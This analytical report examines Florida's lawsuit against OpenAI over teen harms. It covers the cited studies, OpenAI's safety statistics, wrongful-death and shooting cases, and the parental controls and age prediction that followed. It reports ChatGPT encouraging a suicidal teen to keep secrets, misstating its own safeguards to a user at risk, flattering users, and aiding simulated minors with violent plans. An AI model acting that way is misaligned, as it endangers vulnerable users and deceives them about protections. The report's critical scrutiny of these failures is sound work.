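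Florida claims in paragraph 83 that "every investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT leads to the same result". Clark's results contradict this. Some of Florida's other examples may not involve ChatGPT. In paragraph 80, an unnamed chatbot tells a girl who is hearing voices that a trip to the woods would be "a fun adventure". The Stanford article Florida cites for this is about AI companions.

### Surveys, phone data and Reddit posts

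Florida also cites a Common Sense Media survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* by Robb and Mann (2025), for its statement that 72% of teenagers have used AI "for companionship". The survey was nationally representative and covered 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters" to text or talk with at any time. This definition included general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps such as Character.AI and Replika, so the 72% figure cannot show how many teenagers treated ChatGPT as a friend.

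The complaint also says that one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, citing the same survey, puts the figure at a third of teenage users. If the figure covers only users, the share of all teenagers is about 24%.

The evidence on younger children is better because it comes from their devices rather than their memories. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed data that a parental monitoring app collected on 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Florida says that 20% of preteens and 9% of children aged 8 and 9 "are using AI chatbots". Those percentages include every child who used one at least once during that period. The 9% figure represents 49 of 522 children.

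The median user of any age spent 0.18 minutes a day typing into AI apps, or about five minutes a month, but the heaviest user averaged almost three hours a day. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers could not see chatbot use in web browsers or by voice. The sample also consisted of families who had bought monitoring software, and their children may use AI less than others do.

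ChatGPT was by far the most popular app, used by 79% of the children who used any. This supports Florida's claim that OpenAI has users under 13, but the study didn't measure harm. Florida also quotes a separate warning by Anne Maheux, the lead researcher, that agreeable chatbots "may lead" young people to expect friends and partners never to disagree. Florida introduces her remark by saying that ChatGPT's design "damages" young people's ability to form normal relationships, which presents a possible risk as an established fact.

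The complaint's claims about addiction rest largely on research at Drexel University. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts by people who appeared to be 13 to 17. Many described losing sleep, falling behind at school or drifting away from friends. Together, the posts showed all six signs in a common model of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse.

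Florida presents these findings as being about "AI such as ChatGPT", but every post came from a forum about Character.AI, another company's product, which lets users talk to invented characters. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". That is a sensible way to study people who are struggling, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The researchers avoided calling the teenagers addicts. The quotation about "AI addiction" in paragraph 85 comes from a doctor writing for a website called Addiction Center, and she offers no data in the passage Florida quotes.

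A Florida Atlantic University survey seems more directly relevant. According to the complaint, 13% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had been exposed to suicidal messages, and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. The numbers are worrying but cover chatbots in general. Florida took them from a news article published about two weeks before it sued.

Florida's evidence of cognitive decline is even weaker as a warning about danger. In its main example, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded brain activity in people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those using ChatGPT. According to the complaint, 83% of the AI users could not remember a passage they had just written. People may well learn less from an essay they didn't fully write, but Florida's phrase "physiological" expense suggests lasting damage to the brain, which is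 a different claim. The state also says that a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft found that excessive AI use "leads to" weaker judgment. The study's title describes a survey of "self-reported" effects, which can't establish that AI use caused them. Other cited work deals with students' reasoning and doctors' diagnoses. This research could help Florida argue that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT as a study aid, but it has little to do with suicide or violence.

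### Which warnings came in time

The table sets the main studies against two decisions: the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and the sycophantic update of April 2025.

| Study | Did it test ChatGPT? | Does it show cause? | When did it appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, GPT-4o | Only an association between heavy use and worse outcomes | March 2025, after the launch but a month before the update |
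| Robb and Mann | Partly, along with companion apps | No, it measures use and attitudes | July 2025, after both |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | No, Character.AI | No, it collects teenagers' own accounts | July 2025, after both |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Yes, GPT-4o | It shows what ChatGPT wrote, not the effect on a reader | August 2025, after both |
| Clark | Yes, with nine others | It shows what chatbots wrote, not the effect on a reader | August 2025, after both |
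| Maheux and colleagues | Mostly | No, it measures use | February 2026, after both |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Yes | It compares people during a writing task, not lasting decline | June 2025, after both |

Only one of the works Florida cites in these paragraphs predates the GPT-4o launch. It is an April 2024 article in *Frontiers in Psychology* that proposed a reason people might come to rely on chatbots. Expecting a company to cancel a launch over that article would be unreasonable.

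The studies are more relevant to OpenAI's later decisions. The *Fake Friend* results became public on 6 August 2025, a day before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, but OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until February 2026. By October 2025, when Altman said ChatGPT could become friendlier again, five of the seven studies in the table had raised concerns about dependence, bad advice or companionship. Florida could ask what OpenAI did with that research before making those decisions. In these paragraphs, however, the state presents the studies as general proof that ChatGPT is dangerous and does not connect them to particular decisions.

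### What OpenAI knew and published

OpenAI knew long before GPT-4o that its models could give dangerous advice to people at risk. In paragraph 161, Florida relies on the company's 2023 report on GPT-4. In the safety material for that model, OpenAI listed the harmful content that testers had deliberately drawn out of an early version, starting with "advice or encouragement for self harm behaviors".

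Unlike the outside studies, this passage predates the launch of GPT-4o, which came 14 months after OpenAI published it. OpenAI can answer that it was describing an early version and that testing is meant to find such problems. That is a fair reply to the charge that it hid the danger, but the reply makes it harder for the company to argue that self-harm was an unexpected use of ChatGPT.

The MIT trial is further evidence that OpenAI knew about the risks. Four of its 11 authors worked at OpenAI, so the company knew the results firsthand. Florida calls it "a recent MIT Media Lab study" and, surprisingly, does not mention OpenAI's part in it. A month before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's researchers had called for more work on whether chatbots can handle emotional conversations without encouraging dependence. OpenAI then released the update without testing it for sycophancy. The trial had given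 the company a reason to check for sycophancy, though it did not predict the problem.

By October 2025, OpenAI had estimates of how many people were involved. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company gave the percentages of weekly users whose conversations showed three kinds of warning sign. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*. On that basis, the percentages mean at least the following numbers of people each week:

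| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People worldwide | People per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1,500 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700 |

The last column gives a rough idea of the scale in Florida, where the complaint says ChatGPT has millions of users. If Florida's users resemble those elsewhere, about 1,500 of every million would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI warned that its detection system produces false alarms and that the estimates could change a great deal as its methods improve. It did not say how many of these users were minors.

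The estimates show that even a small failure rate in conversations with users in crisis could affect many people. They undermine any suggestion that such users were too rare to plan for, at least from October 2025. ChatGPT did not necessarily harm these users. Any product with 800 million users will reach many who are suicidal or psychotic for unrelated reasons, and some may have received good advice from it.

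The test results in the same post could help Florida's case even more. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas. The GPT-5 model of August 2025 met OpenAI's standards in 77% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, 50% of those about emotional reliance, and only 27% of those about other mental health problems. An updated GPT-5 scored 91%, 97% and 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail, so it would be wrong to apply these failure rates to the 1.2 million people in the table. Still, the updated model's much higher scores suggest that the August model had a lot of room for improvement when OpenAI made it the default.

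Clinicians also found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about self-harm and suicide, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 39% fewer about other mental health problems. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so these figures are approximate. But OpenAI knew from them that GPT-4o was considerably worse for people in distress, and it kept the model available for more than three months afterwards, though it had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

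OpenAI also announced that its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. This admission is useful to Florida because the company had named dependence as a risk in the GPT-4o system card but took more than a year to make it a routine test.

### How newer models respond to people at risk

Research from 2026 is mixed on whether these changes have worked. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that most chatbots gave crisis resources when researchers imitated how teenagers talk about suicide. Newer versions responded much better than older ones to explicit statements. The review also describes serious failures in other tests with simulated teenagers, including Clark's, in which some chatbots missed an indirect reference to suicide.

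To address risks that build up over a conversation, OpenAI has tried giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier warning signs. In internal tests of everyday conversations, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. If that result holds up, the summaries do little to reduce ChatGPT's popularity, which makes it harder to justify not having introduced them sooner. OpenAI still describes the general problem as difficult and long-term.

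Tests about violence produced worse results. *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026) describes an investigation that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published that March. Researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in Virginia and one in Dublin, and sent ten chatbots hundreds of prompts about school shootings, bombings and other attacks. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. These prompts were also designed to expose failures, but the result suggests that better handling of suicide had not solved the wider problem of chatbots giving minors dangerous advice.

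Research has also found benefits. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which combines the results of many studies of adolescents and young adults, found small to moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress. Engagement affected how well the chatbots worked, and reminders to return made programmes for changing health behaviour more effective. This complicates Florida's argument, since a feature that brings people back can be part of a treatment. But the studies tested chatbots as health interventions, so they do not show that an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT helps a depressed teenager.

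The Drexel group found both effects in a larger study of companion apps, published three months after Florida sued. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort, recognition and a chance to practise relationships, but also dependence and disruption to their school and social lives. Knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not protect them from guilt or grief. A remedy that relies on reminding users that ChatGPT is a machine may therefore not do much for those who are already attached to it.

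Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. More than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. The survey was released a week after Florida filed its suit. Researchers still don't know whether chatbots make young people's mental health worse or whether young people who are already struggling are more likely to seek out chatbots. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported that Maheux wants studies that follow children over time to answer that question.

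## Individual deaths and attacks as evidence

Florida relies on individual cases to argue that ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths, which surveys and experiments cannot show. In paragraphs 67 and 87–102 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office describes 11 ChatGPT users who died, attacked other people, or are suspected of attacking them. Paragraph 169 links GPT-4o to five users: Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking, Jesse Van Rootselaar, Sam Nelson and Allan Brooks. Brooks had a delusion about mathematics that did not end in a death.

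These cases are some of the most disturbing material in the complaint, but they do little to support the claim that a rushed launch caused harm. They are better evidence of what OpenAI did, or failed to do, after its systems or staff detected signs of danger, though Florida barely uses them for that purpose.

### What a single case can show

If the chat logs are genuine, an individual case can prove what ChatGPT wrote to someone and whether a safeguard failed. It may also show what the company knew. It cannot show how often such failures happen, and it rarely shows what the person would have done without ChatGPT.

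Much of Florida's detail comes from the complaints of families who are suing OpenAI, and their lawyers naturally quoted the worst exchanges. Four of the six bullet points in paragraph 99 have no footnote. Paragraph 100 includes an answer about weapons that a *Mother Jones* journalist obtained while pretending to plan an attack. Florida presents it alongside the real attacks, and only the article's title, in a footnote, shows that it was a test.

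Besides the four cases below, Florida describes the suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, and the death of Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents say ChatGPT told him a dangerous mixture of drugs was safe. It also describes violence committed by or attributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg, Samuel Whittemore, Matthew Livelsberger, Hisham Abugharbieh and Darron Lee.

| Case | Model, according to Florida | Earlier warning signs | What OpenAI did | Decision closest to the harm |
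|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | GPT-4o | Automated system flagged 377 messages, his family alleges | ChatGPT suggested help more than 100 times, OpenAI says, but kept talking | How ChatGPT should discuss self-harm |
| Joshua Enneking | GPT-4o | No public report of any | Did not alert anyone, according to Florida | Whether a human hears about a crisis |
| Florida State University | Not stated | No public report of any | No public report of any action before the attack | Whether ChatGPT connects one question with another |
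| Tumbler Ridge | GPT-4o | Safety team flagged the account in June 2025 | Did not alert the police | When to contact the police |

### Adam Raine

Raine started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his family's lawyers allege that by late autumn he was confiding in ChatGPT about anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and that it presented itself as the only one who understood him. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it between them. OpenAI will have trouble explaining that exchange, because discouraging a child from telling his family is worse than failing to suggest it.

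Florida exaggerates at least one detail. It says ChatGPT wrote Raine's suicide note, but his family's lawyers allege that it offered to write a first draft.

The family's most important evidence of what OpenAI knew is a set of automated scores. According to Tech Policy Press, the lawsuit says the company's systems monitored the conversations in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Yet his parents say the last image he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to Courthouse News.

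Those numbers suggest two separate failures. The system did not detect the danger in the final image. It had already detected danger in hundreds of messages, but the family alleges that nothing happened as a result, which better detection would not have fixed. The published accounts describe a program scoring messages, not an employee reading them, so they show what OpenAI's software detected but not that anyone at the company knew about Raine.

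Florida does not mention the 377 flagged messages in its account of Raine. It alleges in paragraph 90 that ChatGPT "never refused to participate in Adam's discussions". If this means that ChatGPT never ended a conversation, it may well be true, since the family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's rules prohibited the model from doing so. But a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that ChatGPT never tried to direct Raine to help, which the record contradicts. Fortune (2025), describing the family's allegations, reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

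OpenAI puts the number much higher. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) quotes the filing as referring to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". Even if each suggestion followed a different flagged message, ChatGPT probably made no such suggestion after most of the 377 flagged messages. Suggesting a crisis line also does not undo dangerous advice in the same conversation.

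OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It says Raine told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that in his last weeks people had ignored his repeated requests for help. This is a serious argument, since he might have died without ChatGPT. But OpenAI's evidence is what Raine typed into ChatGPT, and the more clearly he described his history there, the more reason there was for ChatGPT to treat him as a high-risk user.

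The company's third answer is that Raine misused the product. Its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*. The last rule suggests that OpenAI will say he got around some refusals, which would be another problem for Florida's "never refused" claim. But the terms are a weak factual defence, because a contract is unlikely to stop a suicidal 16-year-old, and Florida alleges that OpenAI had no way to verify a user's age.

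Outsiders cannot yet settle the dispute over what ChatGPT told him, because OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. OpenAI wrote that the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The full transcripts should show how many times ChatGPT suggested help and what it wrote next.

The family's best argument about design concerns the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, which OpenAI changed twice, according to the amended complaint. Until May 2024, the lawyers say, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse outright when someone asked about self-harm. On 8 May, five days before the launch, OpenAI told it to give such users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or leave the conversation, though also not to encourage self-harm. On 12 February 2025, the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told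 the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

The lawyers link the February change to a sharp rise in Raine's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. Messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But his total use grew by a similar factor, so the share of his messages about self-harm may have changed little. His mental health was also getting worse during those months. The lawyers themselves say ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January, before the change.

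The May 2024 rule is a more plausible cause because it was in force the whole time Raine used ChatGPT. OpenAI could defend the rule on the grounds that a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. The lawyers say the company's real reason was that refusals shortened conversations. If internal documents support that, Raine's case would fit Florida's central charge far better than it does now.

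### Joshua Enneking

Enneking is the only Floridian among the five people in paragraph 169, yet Florida gives him one bullet point and does not mention there that he lived in the state. This is a strange way to use a death in Florida, because the lawsuit has to show injuries to Floridians.

Florida alleges that in 2025 ChatGPT "manipulated" Enneking into suicide, insulted him and gave him advice about obtaining a weapon. The allegation comes from the complaint in the lawsuit over his death, filed in San Francisco in November 2025. Florida says that the insults came "readily", which may mean that he had asked for them. If so, they could be a form of sycophancy, in which the model agreed with his contempt for himself. If he had not asked for them, they are hard to reconcile with Florida's theory that ChatGPT was designed to flatter people.

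A more specific allegation is that ChatGPT told Enneking it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he described an imminent and specific plan, but didn't. If so, ChatGPT misstated its own safeguards to someone whose life was at risk. That could support the deception claim as well as the safety claims, though Florida doesn't develop the point. OpenAI's procedures in 2025 would be the important evidence. If the company had a way to alert the authorities, it should have records of why it didn't do so for Enneking. If it had no way to do so, the question is why ChatGPT told him it would. In either case, the failure had little to do with the catastrophic-risk tests that OpenAI allegedly rushed.

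### The shooting at Florida State University

Florida's suit was prompted partly by the attack on 17 April 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. The attack killed two people, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba. The complaint alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, had asked ChatGPT about notoriety, firearms and when the campus was busy. Less than a day before the attack, he allegedly also asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university.

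The civil complaint relies on a private lawsuit for its account of Ikner's chats. All five footnotes to that account cite the lawsuit, which the widow of one of the victims filed in federal court in Florida in May. State prosecutors had already done an initial review of the chat logs, but the attorney general's office may have wanted to keep evidence from the criminal investigation of the attack separate.

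Ikner is not on the list in paragraph 169, and Florida does not say which model he used. He may well have used GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default at the time. But the omission leaves the state's most prominent Florida case unconnected to its argument about a rushed release, which concerns only GPT-4o. Florida also does not allege in these paragraphs that OpenAI's systems or staff had flagged his account.

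OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources is probably right for several of Ikner's questions, and he could have found the same facts with a search engine. The reply is less convincing for others. Florida quotes one answer in which ChatGPT composed an explanation of what makes an attack attract national coverage.

The defence also considers each answer separately. A question about a campus building is harmless, as are many questions about guns. They look very different when the same person is also asking about mass shootings, and a human reading all of them might have become alarmed. The design question is therefore whether ChatGPT should have recognised the pattern. OpenAI was still working on this problem in 2026, using summaries of earlier warning signs.

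In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the widow's lawsuit. The company says it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The chat logs should help show whether OpenAI's software, as well as its employees, could have detected his plans.

### The killings in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself, Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. Florida says she killed nine people, but she killed eight, and the ninth death was her own.

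This is the only one of the four cases in which people at OpenAI reportedly knew about the user beforehand. The company's safety team flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but OpenAI did not alert the police. British Columbia sued the company and Altman on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Guardian.

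The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* for the claim that leaders overruled the staff. If the claim is correct, it is the clearest example in any of these cases of OpenAI's leaders rejecting a warning about a particular danger to the public. It is also far more directly connected to the harm than anything the former directors said about Altman. His personal part in the decision needs better evidence, such as messages from June 2025, because readers can easily mistake a claim about "leadership" for a claim about its best-known member.

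Florida uses almost none of this. In its bullet point on Tumbler Ridge, Florida says only that Van Rootselaar killed people after "extensive conversations with ChatGPT", and it cites no source. Yet the accusation was public a month before Florida filed its complaint. On 29 April, Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* that seven victims' families had sued in California and alleged that OpenAI had decided not to warn law enforcement. Florida's prosecutors had just demanded the company's policies on threats and cooperation with the police, so the state clearly knew the issue was important.

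The link to GPT-4o is much weaker. GPT-4o was the default model when the safety team flagged the account, but GPT-5 had replaced it six months before the attack. Florida gives no source for its statement that Van Rootselaar used GPT-4o, and no dates for her conversations. A better-tested model might have responded to her differently in June, but by then the company had noticed her and still had to decide what to do about it.

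That decision did not necessarily put growth ahead of safety. Reporting users to the police has drawbacks, especially for people who write violent fiction or have frightening thoughts they would never act on. A company might decline to report someone because it doubted the threat, wanted to protect privacy, or feared that customers would stop confiding in its product. Only the last is a commercial motive. Nobody can be sure that a warning in June would have prevented an attack the following February, although the province alleges that it could have.

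Altman has since apologised publicly. The province alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI did not deliver the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants money for the area's recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's costs include mental health care and replacing the school, which is being demolished.

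### Where the families' lawsuits stand

The California cases have moved slowly. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that 13 lawsuits be coordinated, including those over Raine and Soelberg, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also lists Enneking's and Brooks's cases. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but does not establish that any claim is true. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), which counts 12 cases, reported that they would be on hold until a trial judge took over.

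A federal judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a federal lawsuit over the Soelberg killings was too similar to the state case, and let both proceed at the same time, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

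On 2 September, 30 more people sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, including teachers and students who were at the school, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia then filed its own suit. Premier David Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

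In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, in separate but coordinated cases that share lawyers and long identical passages. The number of lawsuits shows how many people blame ChatGPT, but complaints that repeat one another are not independent evidence.

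Habib's father, who lives in Lebanon, told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that conversations with ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. When KQED published the interview on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. By then, no ruling on the cause of any of these deaths, no settlement and no trial date had become public.

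## Safety promises to parents and the safeguards behind them

Florida blames ChatGPT for deaths and attacks, and also accuses OpenAI of telling parents that it was safe. The state is right that the main protections for teenagers arrived about three years after ChatGPT did, and that a determined teenager could get around several of them. But its account was already out of date when it sued, because it leaves out age prediction, a system OpenAI had begun to introduce in January 2026 to estimate which users are minors.

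### What OpenAI promised

The Florida Attorney General's Office relies mainly on three statements by OpenAI. The company wrote "Built with safety in mind" on its parental controls page and "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" in a LinkedIn post, and it called safety "core to our mission" on a page about its approach to safety.

Two of these are too vague to disprove easily, since a company can build a product with safety in mind and still build it badly. The LinkedIn post is more specific, because protection "by default" should apply to teenagers without anyone switching it on. But OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT "helps" keep teenagers safe. Florida recasts this in its fraud count as a promise that ChatGPT "is safe for teenagers in Florida to use". How much that difference matters depends on the legal meaning of deception.

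Florida's lawyers viewed all three pages on 1 June 2026, and the complaint does not give the date OpenAI first published the statements. The fairest approach is therefore to compare the statements with the safeguards of mid-2026, which were stronger than in any earlier year. Florida would have a better case if it could show that OpenAI had made the same promise to parents in 2024.

OpenAI was more cautious on a help page from around the time of the filing. *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* warned that answers might not suit all ages and advised "caution with exposure to kids, even those who meet our age requirements". This undercuts Florida's allegation that OpenAI made "no effort" to tell the public about the dangers, although the page does not mention self-harm or dependence. It also makes the LinkedIn post look worse, because a parent who saw only the post was reassured and missed the warning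 that a teacher could find on the help page.

Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming to test ChatGPT adequately, but none of the statements it quotes in paragraphs 47–58 is about testing. Much of the advertising there is about what ChatGPT can do, including Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

The posts about healthcare are more relevant to safety than the ones about farming or a family tamale business. According to the complaint, a 2026 study found that people who consulted AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, got the diagnosis wrong as often as people who didn't. In one extreme case, two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study suggests that consulting chatbots didn't help these users, which is a problem for the advertising,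 but it doesn't show that chatbots made people's health worse.

### The safeguards in order

The simplest safeguard is a rule. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, and requires older minors to have a parent's consent. The rest came in stages:

| Date | Change | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT without an account, with extra content filters | No account history from which to estimate an age |
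| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls and distress alerts | They work only if parent and teenager link their accounts |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | It can mistake a teenager for an adult |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues | |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | It still depends on a stated or estimated age |

The April 2024 change made ChatGPT easier for children to reach. OpenAI said in *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) that it wanted to make AI accessible to anyone curious about it. It might use what these visitors typed to improve its models unless they turned that setting off. OpenAI also blocked a wider range of topics for them, so it could already give a stricter version of ChatGPT to people it knew very little about.

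### Parental controls and distress alerts

OpenAI previewed parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued. eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month* described the plan as "seemingly in response to recent cases", though OpenAI had been working on safeguards privately.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent or teenager can invite the other to link accounts. Once the accounts are linked, ChatGPT reduces graphic content, risky viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Only the parent can turn this protection off. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, stop OpenAI from training models on the teenager's conversations, and turn off voice, image generation or memory. Memory, which Florida blames for drawing users in, therefore stays on unless a parent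 turns it off.

The alerts address a failure that Raine's family describes, in which software flagged hundreds of his messages and nothing happened. Now, if software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. At launch, the company was still deciding when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

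These safeguards work only while the teenager's account is linked to a parent's. A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts from his family has a reason to refuse the invitation, and one who accepts can later disconnect, although OpenAI then tells the parent. OpenAI acknowledged that its guardrails were "not foolproof" and that someone could deliberately get around them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which had advised the company, called the controls "a good starting point". In its complaint, Florida cites the group's view that minors should not use AI for companionship but leaves out Torney's qualified approval of the controls.

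Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations even after linking accounts. This protects a teenager who wants to ask about something private, such as sexuality or trouble at home, but it means parents must rely on OpenAI to notice a crisis. When Florida sued, the company said it gave parents "tools to monitor their kids' use of AI", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. "Monitor" overstates what parents get, which is a settings page and an occasional alert.

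### How age prediction works

Parental controls could not help teenagers whose parents did not know about the controls, so OpenAI also planned to estimate users' ages. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* said the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when those principles conflicted. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID* reported Altman's promise that ChatGPT would "default to the under-18 experience" if there was doubt about a user's age.

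The system began to reach users four months later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they have given. If it estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies restrictions similar to those for linked accounts. A false birth date therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the restrictions apply.

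Age prediction can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version, who can get out by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has much less reason to report the mistake than these adults do. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains how a minor can ask for verification if the protections end too soon, but this only works if the minor wants them back.

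OpenAI did not give an error rate when it announced the system. Even a fairly accurate system would miss many teenagers. If it failed to recognise a hypothetical 5% of them, 50,000 out of every million would get the adult version.

That mistake would matter more if the adult version became more explicit. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was introducing the system as it prepared to allow adult content. OpenAI wrote that age prediction would let it "treat adults like adults", so the system had a commercial use as well as a protective one. Florida's complaint does not mention the plan for adult content. If employees or advisers warned that the system was not accurate enough for that purpose, their messages would support the state's central charge much more directly than most of its evidence from insiders.

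### What was in place when Florida sued

In paragraph 73, Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT "has no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". When Florida made this claim, OpenAI had been introducing age prediction for more than four months on its consumer plans, which should include free accounts. It also applied extra protections to anyone who gave an age under 18 when signing up. The claim of "no gatekeeping" therefore looks wrong for people with accounts.

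Florida has a stronger case on verification. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* described the system as age inference, meaning it guesses a user's age from indirect signs. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI still did not verify users' ages in August 2026. The selfie check mainly let adults remove restrictions, so someone wrongly classed as an adult might never face it.

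The state's strongest point on access is its allegation, in paragraph 228, that people could still use ChatGPT without an account. Age prediction relies heavily on an account's history, which these visitors don't have. OpenAI may have given them the safer version because it had too little information about them, but it didn't say so in its January announcement.

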